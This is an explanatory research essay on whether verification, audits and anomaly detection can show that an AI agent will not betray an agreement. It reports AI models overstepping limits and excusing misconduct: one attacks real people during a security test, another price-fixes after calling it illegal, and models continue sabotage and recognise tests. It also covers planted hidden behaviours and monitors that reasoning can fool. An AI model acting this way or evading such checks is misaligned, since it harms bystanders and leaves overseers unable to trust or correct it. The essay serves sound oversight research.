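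Language models are harder to verify because attention multiplies two quantities that both vary with the input. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1. Their product is never greater than either one, so a verifier can use either as its upper bound. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25 but either bound gives 0.5. Always using the smaller of the two would give a tighter bound, but the number of cases would grow exponentially through the layers. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, instead search for the best weighted average of the two at each multiplication.

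They tried this on ten models with one to six layers that judge whether a review is positive. Each of the 1,400 tasks was to find how far one word's numerical representation could move without changing the verdict. At six layers, the new method certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method did. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage."

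The largest language model in these results is the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified that its next token would stay the same throughout a neighborhood of radius 0.002 for 40 percent of 50 samples. The certificates relied on a safety factor that widened the estimated error. With a factor of 1.5, the researchers could certify 54 percent, but a deliberate attack changed the model's output in two cases that the method had certified at smaller radii. They raised the factor to 2, and the attacks stopped succeeding. Because they chose the factor by whether attacks failed, the certificates still depend partly on testing, and they cover only the next token.

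Another kind of proof fixes the prompt and covers every possible response. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that older verification methods are hard to apply to language models because the models have enormous numbers of possible inputs and outputs, they generate text randomly one step at a time, and their harmful responses may be very improbable. The paper therefore bounds the probability of a harmful response. *BEAVER* (2025) does something similar for any property that a program can check, by working through the model's possible responses and their probabilities.

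Suppose such a search has covered responses with a total probability of 0.995, and the ones that break the agreement add up to 0.001. The other 0.005 could go either way, so the agent defects with a probability between 0.001 and 0.006. The engineer needs at most about 0.002, so the search would have to continue until no more than 0.001 was left unexamined. A certificate requires this kind of bound, and unlike sampling, the search can't miss a rare response by bad luck. But the bound holds only for the prompt that somebody supplied, and the engineer doesn't have the prompt that the agent will receive tomorrow.

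### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

Verification methods usually make no use of what a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network would make it easier to prove things about it. They trained 151 single-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and give the largest. There are about 16.8 million such lists, so they could prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 percent. They estimated that this proof takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the list would multiply that by more than 64.

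The networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the next smaller one, then copy whatever they attend to. Because attention blends the numbers' contributions, the researchers could prove that a network gets a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. To cover 10, 50, 30, 20, they check lists such as 10, 50, 10, 20 and 30, 50, 30, 20, which have the same largest and last numbers but only one other value. This takes about four million times fewer operations and proves an average accuracy of at least 95 percent.

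The proof establishes which lists the network gets right, and those make up at least 95 percent of the total. The figure is not the chance that each answer is right. If the decision were one of those lists, the engineer could be certain that the network's answer was right, but otherwise the proof would give her no assurance about it.

Still shorter proofs replaced parts of the network with approximations, for example by assuming that attention depends only on the size of each number. They took around two million operations, but the best of them could prove only about 70 percent. The approximations leave out small irregularities that the researchers couldn't explain, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst case exceeded the actual error by orders of magnitude, which made the guarantee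 worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. That would be a serious obstacle for a network with a hundred layers, since the problem already arose with one.

The method has since also been used to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), citing later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, recommends it because a more accurate account of a mechanism gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. Causal explanations of mechanisms can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and a proof would show exactly which inputs an explanation covers.

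### Defining defection and the situations it covers

Proving that the battery agent won't defect requires a formula for "defects" and another for the situations in which it must not defect. Both formulas exist for the collision adviser, because a handful of numbers describe the aircraft and the network chooses among five possible instructions. They also exist for the game theory programs that prove facts about each other, because cooperating is one of two possible outputs.

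The engineer could try a formula such as "the agent sends at least 400 megawatt-hours west between six and ten tomorrow evening." A computer can check that, but an agent could satisfy it and still betray her by sending the power in surges that trip her breakers or by drawing it all back at one minute past ten. It could also break the formula in good faith, because a repair crew is working on the line or because she has asked it to wait. She can add a clause for each exception she thinks of, but the situation is open-ended, so the list will never be complete.

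The set of situations is easy to define as every possible input up to a certain length. But that set includes forged messages, faulty meters and false reports that her power has arrived, and in many of those the agent ought to keep the charge. She wants a guarantee about the inputs in which she really has delivered, and nobody has a formula that picks those out of all possible combinations of sensor readings and text.

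Researchers who verify language systems have tried to avoid this problem by verifying regions of a model's internal representations. In one of the competition's tasks, a small network has to recognize questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers generated many rewordings of each question, turned each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier must prove that the network recognizes every point in the box. A rewording that nobody generated could still fall outside the box.

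*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies the idea to guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. It found regions where classifiers fail, which testing alone could not show, and it needed no adversarial prompts to do so. It also fitted a statistical model to the representations of harmful content and calculated how much of it each classifier provably catches: 90 percent for the classifier based on GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and 55 percent for BERT. With a more cautious threshold, the figure for BERT rose to 100 percent. These percentages cover only the modeled harm, so they would be little evidence about a betrayal unlike any in the data.

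### Proving safety within a model of the world

David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which would give an AI system a quantitative guarantee with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what must or must not happen, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and err on the side of caution where it can, but it need not describe everything.

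This would let the engineer define defection by what happens to the grid instead of by the agent's text. The specification could require that her hospitals keep their supply until morning, and the world model would predict whether the agent's actions achieve that. Her list of exceptions would shrink, because surges and late withdrawals would show up as lost supply.

The verification competition contains a small version of this idea. Its networks, with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters, predict how power should flow through a grid. The designers attached equations that calculate how badly each prediction violates the balance of power or the limits on lines, generators and voltages. The verifier must prove that the worst violation stays within a tolerance for every pattern of demand close to a chosen one. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge in their report that these changes in demand don't exactly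 follow physical laws.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal verification breaks down outside such controlled settings, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things. Even if they did, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing what verification would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

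The first objection is weaker for a power grid than for a cell, because engineers have good equations for current and voltage. The second is stronger, because in the storm nobody will know which lines are down or which sensors still work. A cautious world model could allow for every combination of failures, but some of those combinations would probably make the bargain impossible for any agent to keep, so the proof would fail even for a loyal agent.

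Supporters of formal methods answer that AI is making proofs much easier to produce. The competition offers some evidence, since Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote the second-place verifier over two months. But easier proofs don't make a world model more accurate. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that agents could learn the world model from experience, in a form that verifiers can analyze, and use it to detect and correct departures from the specification. A learned model's errors are easiest to measure where there is data, so its predictions about a regional collapse would deserve the least trust.

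The engineer could ask for something much smaller, a short program separate from the agent that discharges the battery as soon as a meter records her delivery. Programmers can prove that such a program does what they intended. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favors using AI to produce verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because verified software can't compete with generally capable AI. In this case, the program would have no way to detect the repair crew.

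### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to deal with small errors that combine badly is to stop assuming the worst case. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, where Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied heuristic arguments in 2022. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each either +1 or −1. Without more information about the errors, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. If the errors are independent, the total is typically about 10, and it reaches 50 less than one time in a million. Someone making a heuristic argument treats quantities as independent until there is a reason to think they are connected, and then revises the estimate.

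A proof stays valid whatever people discover later, but discovering a single overlooked connection can overturn a heuristic argument. A certificate based on a heuristic argument would therefore have to assume there are no such connections. That assumption is reasonable for random noise, but less so for an agent whose training may have tuned many parts of the network to work together, or whose owner may have wanted them to. Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations relies on the same assumption.

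### Noticing unusual reasons at the moment of decision

The Alignment Research Center has also proposed a use for such arguments that doesn't require defining defection. In mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers first find an explanation of why a system behaves well on familiar inputs. On a new input, a detector checks whether the same explanation accounts for the output, and raises an alarm if it doesn't. For example, the battery agent might keep agreements in simulations because it registers that the partner has delivered and then follows its rule about promises. If its decision tomorrow depended instead on whether anyone could check its logs, the detector should raise an alarm, even without a definition of betrayal.

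Almost everything about tomorrow will be unusual, so a detector that responds to any unfamiliar pattern would go off at the first sign of a regional collapse, whatever the agent intended. A useful detector has to distinguish unusual circumstances from unusual reasons for the agent's choice, and that requires the kind of explanation that researchers still have trouble producing for a one-layer network.

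Researchers have therefore tested simpler detectors, which look for internal features that differ from those seen in training. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used models trained to answer abnormally under particular conditions, and tried many kinds of internal features and many ways of scoring how unusual they were. Some detectors separated normal from abnormal cases very well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

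Better methods will not remove every gap, because cryptography can hide some planted behavior from any efficient inspection, and not only from tests.

Like counterfactual simulation, a detector would produce a result only after the engineer had sent her power, so something else would have to overrule the agent. The short verified program could do this by discharging the battery whenever the detector goes off. False alarms would then do her little harm, but like a search for failures, the detector would have to catch at least 98 percent of the agents that were about to defect. If both companies trusted the program to overrule the agent, though, she could ask them to let it control the battery from the start.

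## Experiments that would show inspection predicts real decisions

To learn how often inspection misses a disloyal agent, the western engineer needs cases in which inspectors predicted how a system would behave in an unfamiliar, tempting situation and someone then observed what it chose. She can't learn this by inspecting her own agent more closely. A convincing test would meet six conditions.

- Inspectors record their predictions before anyone runs the decision. Afterwards, they can almost always find something in a system that seems to explain what it did.
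- The decision differs from everything the inspectors examined, and in the ways that matter. For the battery agent, that means a partner who has already delivered and cannot retaliate.
- Somebody learns what the system did by a method that doesn't depend on the inspection.
- Some of the systems cooperate and others defect. An inspection that passes everything makes no mistakes about cooperators, and one that fails everything never misses a defector.
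- The systems don't take the decision for a test, or they behave the same way if they do.
- There are enough cases to bound the false pass rate at about 1.7 percent, the engineer's limit.

### Finding planted flaws

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a language model they had trained to exploit the automatic scoring used in training and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams, all with access to the model's weights and training data, worked out the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, which is probably all the western engineer could do.

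Four teams are too few to compare tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that could play the game thousands of times. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some copies learned the behavior from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations gave 56 models.

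The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any was right. It made 16 runs per model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many different plain texts | 58.0% |
| A helper that has it write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
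| A helper that writes the openings of its answers | 51.6% |
| Records of automated stress tests | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a second AI model writes a varied set of prompts, and none of the tools reads the internals of the model being inspected. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, its success rate fell back to about 35 percent.

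White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With a sparse autoencoder that highlighted features about government regulation, the investigator identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points on average.

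Sheshadri and colleagues found several reasons why a tool that works well by itself may not help an investigator. The investigator never used plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper. Steering toward honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. A sparse autoencoder picked out the format of programming competition problems, a strong clue about a model that faked solutions to coding tasks, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the flaw. The engineer therefore can't get a false-pass rate from a tool's accuracy alone, and someone has to measure the whole inspection, including the inspector's judgment.

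All 56 models have a planted behavior, so the investigator never has to recognize a clean one. It can also provoke the behavior. The model that favors Anthropic's researchers does so when the investigator claims to be one, whereas a battery agent might defect only in a situation that nobody can stage. The sample is small too, so even if the investigator had identified all 56 models, the zero-failure bound on its false pass rate would be 5.2 percent, or 19 percent if only the 14 behaviors count as independent cases.

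### Forecasts that researchers checked after release

Unlike auditing games, the replay of ChatGPT conversations by Williams and colleagues concerns ordinary models and what they went on to do in real use. The researchers registered three hypotheses in advance and fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates they were trying to predict, but they had updated their method after the model's release.

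The first hypothesis failed because the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The second, that the replay would predict rates better than a method based on prompts that had previously caused misbehavior, received modest support (p = 0.047), with the replay coming closer in 6 of 9 categories. The third was that no new kind of misbehavior would appear more than about three times in 100,000 replies, and the researchers found none. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, though some correlation is expected because misbehavior that is common in one release is often common in the next.

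The replay did best on whether the model recognized it as a test. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behavior and asked which came from evaluations, it picked out at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from standard tests and mislabeled only 5.4 percent of real conversations as evaluations. On this measure and two others, the rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

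The researchers also tested how realistic their simulated software tools were by having a second model pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. The model initially chose the simulated record 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, about chance, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code files, past tool responses and read-only network services. Inspectors with good logs could probably simulate an ordinary day at the battery just as convincingly.

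Williams and colleagues have no logs of a regional collapse, and they warn that their results do not show robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. They did measure the effect of a milder shift. When they replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

The same AI grader labeled both the simulated and the real replies, which also weakens the check on the outcome. If a model deceived people in a way the grader couldn't detect, the grader would miss it in both sets, and the forecast would still appear accurate.

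### What inspectors said before a real incident

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people uninvolved in the exercise. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Several organizations had inspected the model before its release the previous month, so their findings can be compared with what it did.

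Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) put the risk from misalignment at "very low" and described Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. It also reported that Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 did. In some of these cases, its activations indicated that it knew it was breaking the rules. Andon Labs, an outside tester, ran a simulated vending business with Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then did it anyway. At one point it reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were only part of the simulation.

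Before release, the institute had tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. The model never did so unprompted, but when testers placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it actively continued 14 percent of the time, compared with 1 or 2 percent for three earlier Claude models. The institute said that these tests did not cover other kinds of risk.

So inspectors had found that the model pursued tasks recklessly and tended to excuse misconduct as simulated, but they had not found how far it would go. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about separate incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, one of which also involved Mythos 5. It wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. Anthropic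 later raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low. Nobody can say whether the incidents refuted the original rating, because "very low" came without a number, which a certificate has to include.

### Reproducing the incident in simulation

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation at the institute. They took the summary of past work that the model relied on shortly before a key step, removed text that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the responses. In some runs they added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the target was a real person outside the exercise.

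Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they stopped and asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to say, more than half the time, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said this. An engineer who only asked such an agent about its intentions would have expected it not to attack.

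Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish its task. When asked whether the target was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model, all of them in favor of the target being simulated. The researchers think that training may have favored such reasoning, but they had no access to the training process.

They also built 100 new scenarios and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 carried an attack on an outside party through to the final stage in 60 percent of runs. The rate was 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 8 percent for Opus 4.8, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 percent for Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never reached that stage.

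Simulation therefore reproduced the behavior easily, but only after the incident had shown the researchers what to simulate. Inspectors could probably have provoked it in June if they had thought of the scenario. The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. When Anthropic simulated its own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time. For Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30 percent, far above the institute's 1 and 0.3 percent. The two tests set different tasks and counted different actions, so neither figure is necessarily wrong, but an engineer who needed one number for Mythos 5.1 would have no good way to choose between them.

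The rates for newer models may also be low because those models recognize the test more often. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs that it might be in an alignment test, and later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those later models were better behaved or better at recognizing the test. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra concluded that its tool results were fabricated, but it still attacked in about a third.

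### The experiment that nobody has run

The table compares these studies with the six conditions. It also includes the small networks that Li and colleagues trained on strings of parentheses. The networks' internals helped predict how they would label unfamiliar strings.

| Study | Prediction came first | Unlike anything inspected | Independent outcome | Cooperators and defectors | Not taken for a test | Cases |
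|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing games | Yes | No | Yes | Flawed models only | Unclear | 56 models |
| Deployment forecasts | Yes, for GPT-5.4 | No | Same grader for both | Yes, as rates | Mostly | 60 forecasts |
| Reconstructed incident | No | No | Yes, for the real event | Yes, in simulation | Varies by model | 8 models |
| Parentheses networks | Yes, on new networks | Yes | Yes | Two rules, nothing to gain | Yes | 270 networks |

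The parentheses study comes closest to such an experiment, but a network in it gains nothing by choosing one label over another. The missing experiment would keep the study's design and add a reason to defect.

Researchers would train several hundred models to share resources with partners under agreements. The partner could retaliate in every training situation, so a model could do well in training by following either of two rules: always keep its word, or keep it only under threat. The researchers would vary the starting model, the examples, the reward for profit and the random starting weights, but would never train a model to betray anybody. Some models would presumably learn the first rule and others the second, and the researchers would run a small pilot to check whether both kinds appear often enough.

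Inspectors who took no part in the training would then receive the models. They could run them on any familiar input, read their activations and build probes. Like the engineer, they would have a description of the final decision, but they couldn't run the models on it. They would give a third party a pass or fail for each model. The third party would wait for these verdicts before presenting the models with the decision, in which the partner has delivered and can no longer retaliate.

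The first run would count as the outcome. The third party should then repeat the decision many times, because a single run can be unrepresentative. In one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, a model stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real. When the researchers reran the model from the same transcript, it continued the attack in most runs. Scoring only the original run would have marked an inspector wrong for predicting what the model usually did.

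Keeping the models from suspecting a test would be the hardest part. The decision could come in the middle of routine work copied from real records, and could affect something real but minor, such as computing time that another project needs. The institute tried to make its tests more realistic before the release of Mythos 5. In the unprompted tests, the model never mentioned that it might be in a test. But when testers showed it pairs of real records and imitations, it identified the real one 84 percent of the time. The researchers could tell a random half of the models that the decision is a test, to see whether suspicion changes their behavior. Smaller models would be less likely to recognize a test, but they would resemble the battery agent less.

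### How many models it would take

Only models that defect provide evidence about the false pass rate. If the inspection catches every defector, the experiment needs about 174 of them to bring the upper bound on that rate down to the engineer's limit of 1.7 percent. A few misses would raise the number needed considerably.

| Defectors that pass the inspection | Defecting models needed |
|---|---|
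| 0 | 174 |
| 1 | 276 |
| 2 | 367 |

An inspection that only just meets the requirement would almost certainly fail to prove that it does. If its actual false-pass rate were 1 percent, it would have only a 17 percent chance of catching all 174 defectors. At 0.1 percent, the chance would be 84 percent. The researchers also can't choose how many models will defect. If one in ten does, they need about 1,740 models to get 174 defectors, and the cooperative majority would give a precise estimate of how often the inspection wrongly fails cooperative models.

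The 174 defectors must also differ enough to count as separate cases. Models from the same training recipe with different random starting weights may all have nearly the same flaw, so an inspection that catches one may catch them all. The researchers should therefore use many recipes and test the inspectors on recipes they have never seen. The researchers should also have someone predict each model's choice from its recipe alone. In the parentheses study, such predictions were excellent for familiar designs and almost worthless for new ones, so inspectors would have to beat these predictions on the new recipes to show that inspection had helped.

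Even then, the bound would cover only the mixture of defectors that the researchers produced. Bounding the false pass rate separately for ten kinds of defector would require 174 of each kind.

### Whether the result would apply to natural systems

Model organisms may be easier to catch than systems that become untrustworthy by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model to have one narrow behavior changes a small part of its internal representations, which inspectors may find easy to read. A flaw that arose gradually over long training might be spread more widely. But some model organisms may be harder to catch, because researchers train them specifically to withstand questioning, and most systems that become untrustworthy by accident have had no such training.

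Auditing success depended heavily on how the models were trained. With the same planted behaviors, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which type a future system will resemble, so an inspector who tested a tool on only the easiest type would trust it far too much.

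The proposed experiment avoids part of this problem because nobody plants the betrayal, but the researchers would still have designed the training to make betrayal likely. If natural defectors were five times as likely to pass the inspection as the ones in the experiment, the engineer would need to bound the experiment's miss rate at about 0.34 percent, which would take 876 defecting models without a miss. The factor of five is an illustration. Researchers could estimate the real factor only by testing the same inspection on natural systems whose failures they already know.

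A few such systems exist. Williams and colleagues found that their replay would have revealed "calculator hacking" before release, though nobody had planted it. Researchers could also give inspectors an unnamed June version of Mythos 5, together with models that behaved better in similar circumstances. This would at least show whether the tools that work best on model organisms also work best on natural systems. There are far too few known incidents to establish a 1.7 percent bound. Researchers would also have to exclude any model or inspector that had read about the incidents.

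Results on model organisms are therefore more useful for ruling an inspection out than for validating it. If the inspection misses 10 percent of planted defectors, the engineer has no reason to expect it to do better with natural ones. Even if it catches all of them, she still needs a reason to think natural defectors look similar.

### Raising the stakes one step at a time

Inspectors could watch the agent make a series of real decisions in which it has more and more to gain by defecting. It might first have the chance to withhold a few kilowatt-hours from a partner who would barely notice, then enough to power a street, then a town. If it kept every agreement, the inspectors would extrapolate to the battery decision for the whole region.

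How much this helps depends on where agents start to defect. Suppose the ladder has ten rungs, and the engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent will start defecting at some rung and defect at every one above it. If each rung is equally likely to be the starting point, nine clean rungs lower the probability of defection at the top from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent, which is still more than five times the 0.2 percent she can accept. With 56 equally likely rungs, 55 clean ones would bring the probability down to her limit, but the last test before the real decision would then be nearly as dangerous as the decision itself.

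Assuming that a defector is equally likely to defect at any rung is also generous. If every defector waits for the largest prize, the engineer learns nothing from nine rungs without a defection. The rungs may also differ in more than size, since someone can compensate a partner for a lost kilowatt-hour but not for a night without power in a storm.

Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios have five stages, each less acceptable than the one before. Every model often took the first step, which was only to investigate an outside target, but the share that reached the last stage ranged from 0 to 60 percent. Behavior at the first stage therefore did not separate the dangerous models from the others. A model's reason for stopping might have been more informative. Opus 5 and the later Claude models mostly reasoned that going further was out of bounds or harmful. GPT-5.5 never reached the last stage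 either, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might get there if given an easier opportunity.

Researchers can test extrapolation in the proposed experiment because its top rung is harmless. They could measure the ladder's false pass rate as the share of top-rung defectors that didn't defect on any lower rung. This would show whether defectors tend to reveal themselves early when the prizes are small, but not whether they do so when the top prize is a region's power supply.

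### Combining several inspections

No single inspection has come near a 1.7 percent false pass rate on an unfamiliar betrayal, but several weaker ones might reach it together. If each of three inspections passes 10 percent of defectors, their errors are independent, and an agent must pass all three, the combined false pass rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. For 95 percent of cooperative agents to pass all three, each inspection would have to pass about 98.3 percent of them.

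If the same defectors fool every inspection, the combined miss rate stays at 10 percent. The table shows intermediate cases, in which some defectors fool all three inspections and the errors are otherwise independent. In each case, every inspection misses 10 percent of defectors overall.

| Defectors that fool all three | Combined false pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
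| 10% | 10% |

If the inspections all miss the same 2 percent of defectors, that is enough to exceed the engineer's limit, and adding a fourth or fifth inspection that misses them too wouldn't help.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) argues for combining checks in this way. Developers would run about half a dozen largely independent checks, such as interpretability audits, attempts to provoke bad behavior, and monitoring after release. If a check found a problem, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. The paper acknowledges that no single check is reliable enough, but expects that no AI system of roughly human ability could evade all of them at once. It does not expect this to hold for systems well beyond human ability, and it gives no measurements of how often the checks fail together.

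The cybersecurity incidents exposed a blind spot in new monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's written reasoning to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. Any other check that relied on the same reasoning could make the same mistake. The classifiers that block cybersecurity work in Fable 5 would have stopped the attack, because they respond to the kind of work regardless of how the model justifies it. Inspections that use different evidence are more likely to fail independently.

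One inspector with several tools is a poor substitute for several inspections. In the auditing experiments, the investigator found models that deferred to users in 41 of 64 runs when it had records of automated stress tests, compared with 17 without them. But it relied on the records so heavily that it recognized models with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. Two separate investigators could have caught more of both kinds of model.

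Repeated retraining also weakens the checks. Each time developers retrain a model that failed, they favor models that pass, including any that pass because the checks miss their flaws. Anthropic's proposal suggests that a full set of excellent checks might survive thousands of rounds of retraining, while a handful of rounds could defeat two or three checks. Even without this effect, the number of failed attempts matters. If nine attempts in ten produce a defector, an agent that passes a combined inspection with a 0.1 percent false pass rate still has about a 0.9 percent chance of defecting, more than four times the risk the engineer can accept. She should therefore ask the eastern company how many earlier versions of its agent failed.

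Inspectors can measure how much the three inspections' errors overlap by running all three on the same 174 defectors. If the errors are independent, each inspection should pass about 17 defectors, any two should pass about 2 in common, and probably none will pass all three. If the inspections mostly pass the same defectors, a certificate based on multiplying their error rates would understate the chance that a defector passes all three. Anthropic's proposal adds a harder test, in which researchers who know every check deliberately build a misaligned model to get past all of them. Success would reveal a blind spot that the inspections share, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers can't build every possible misaligned model.
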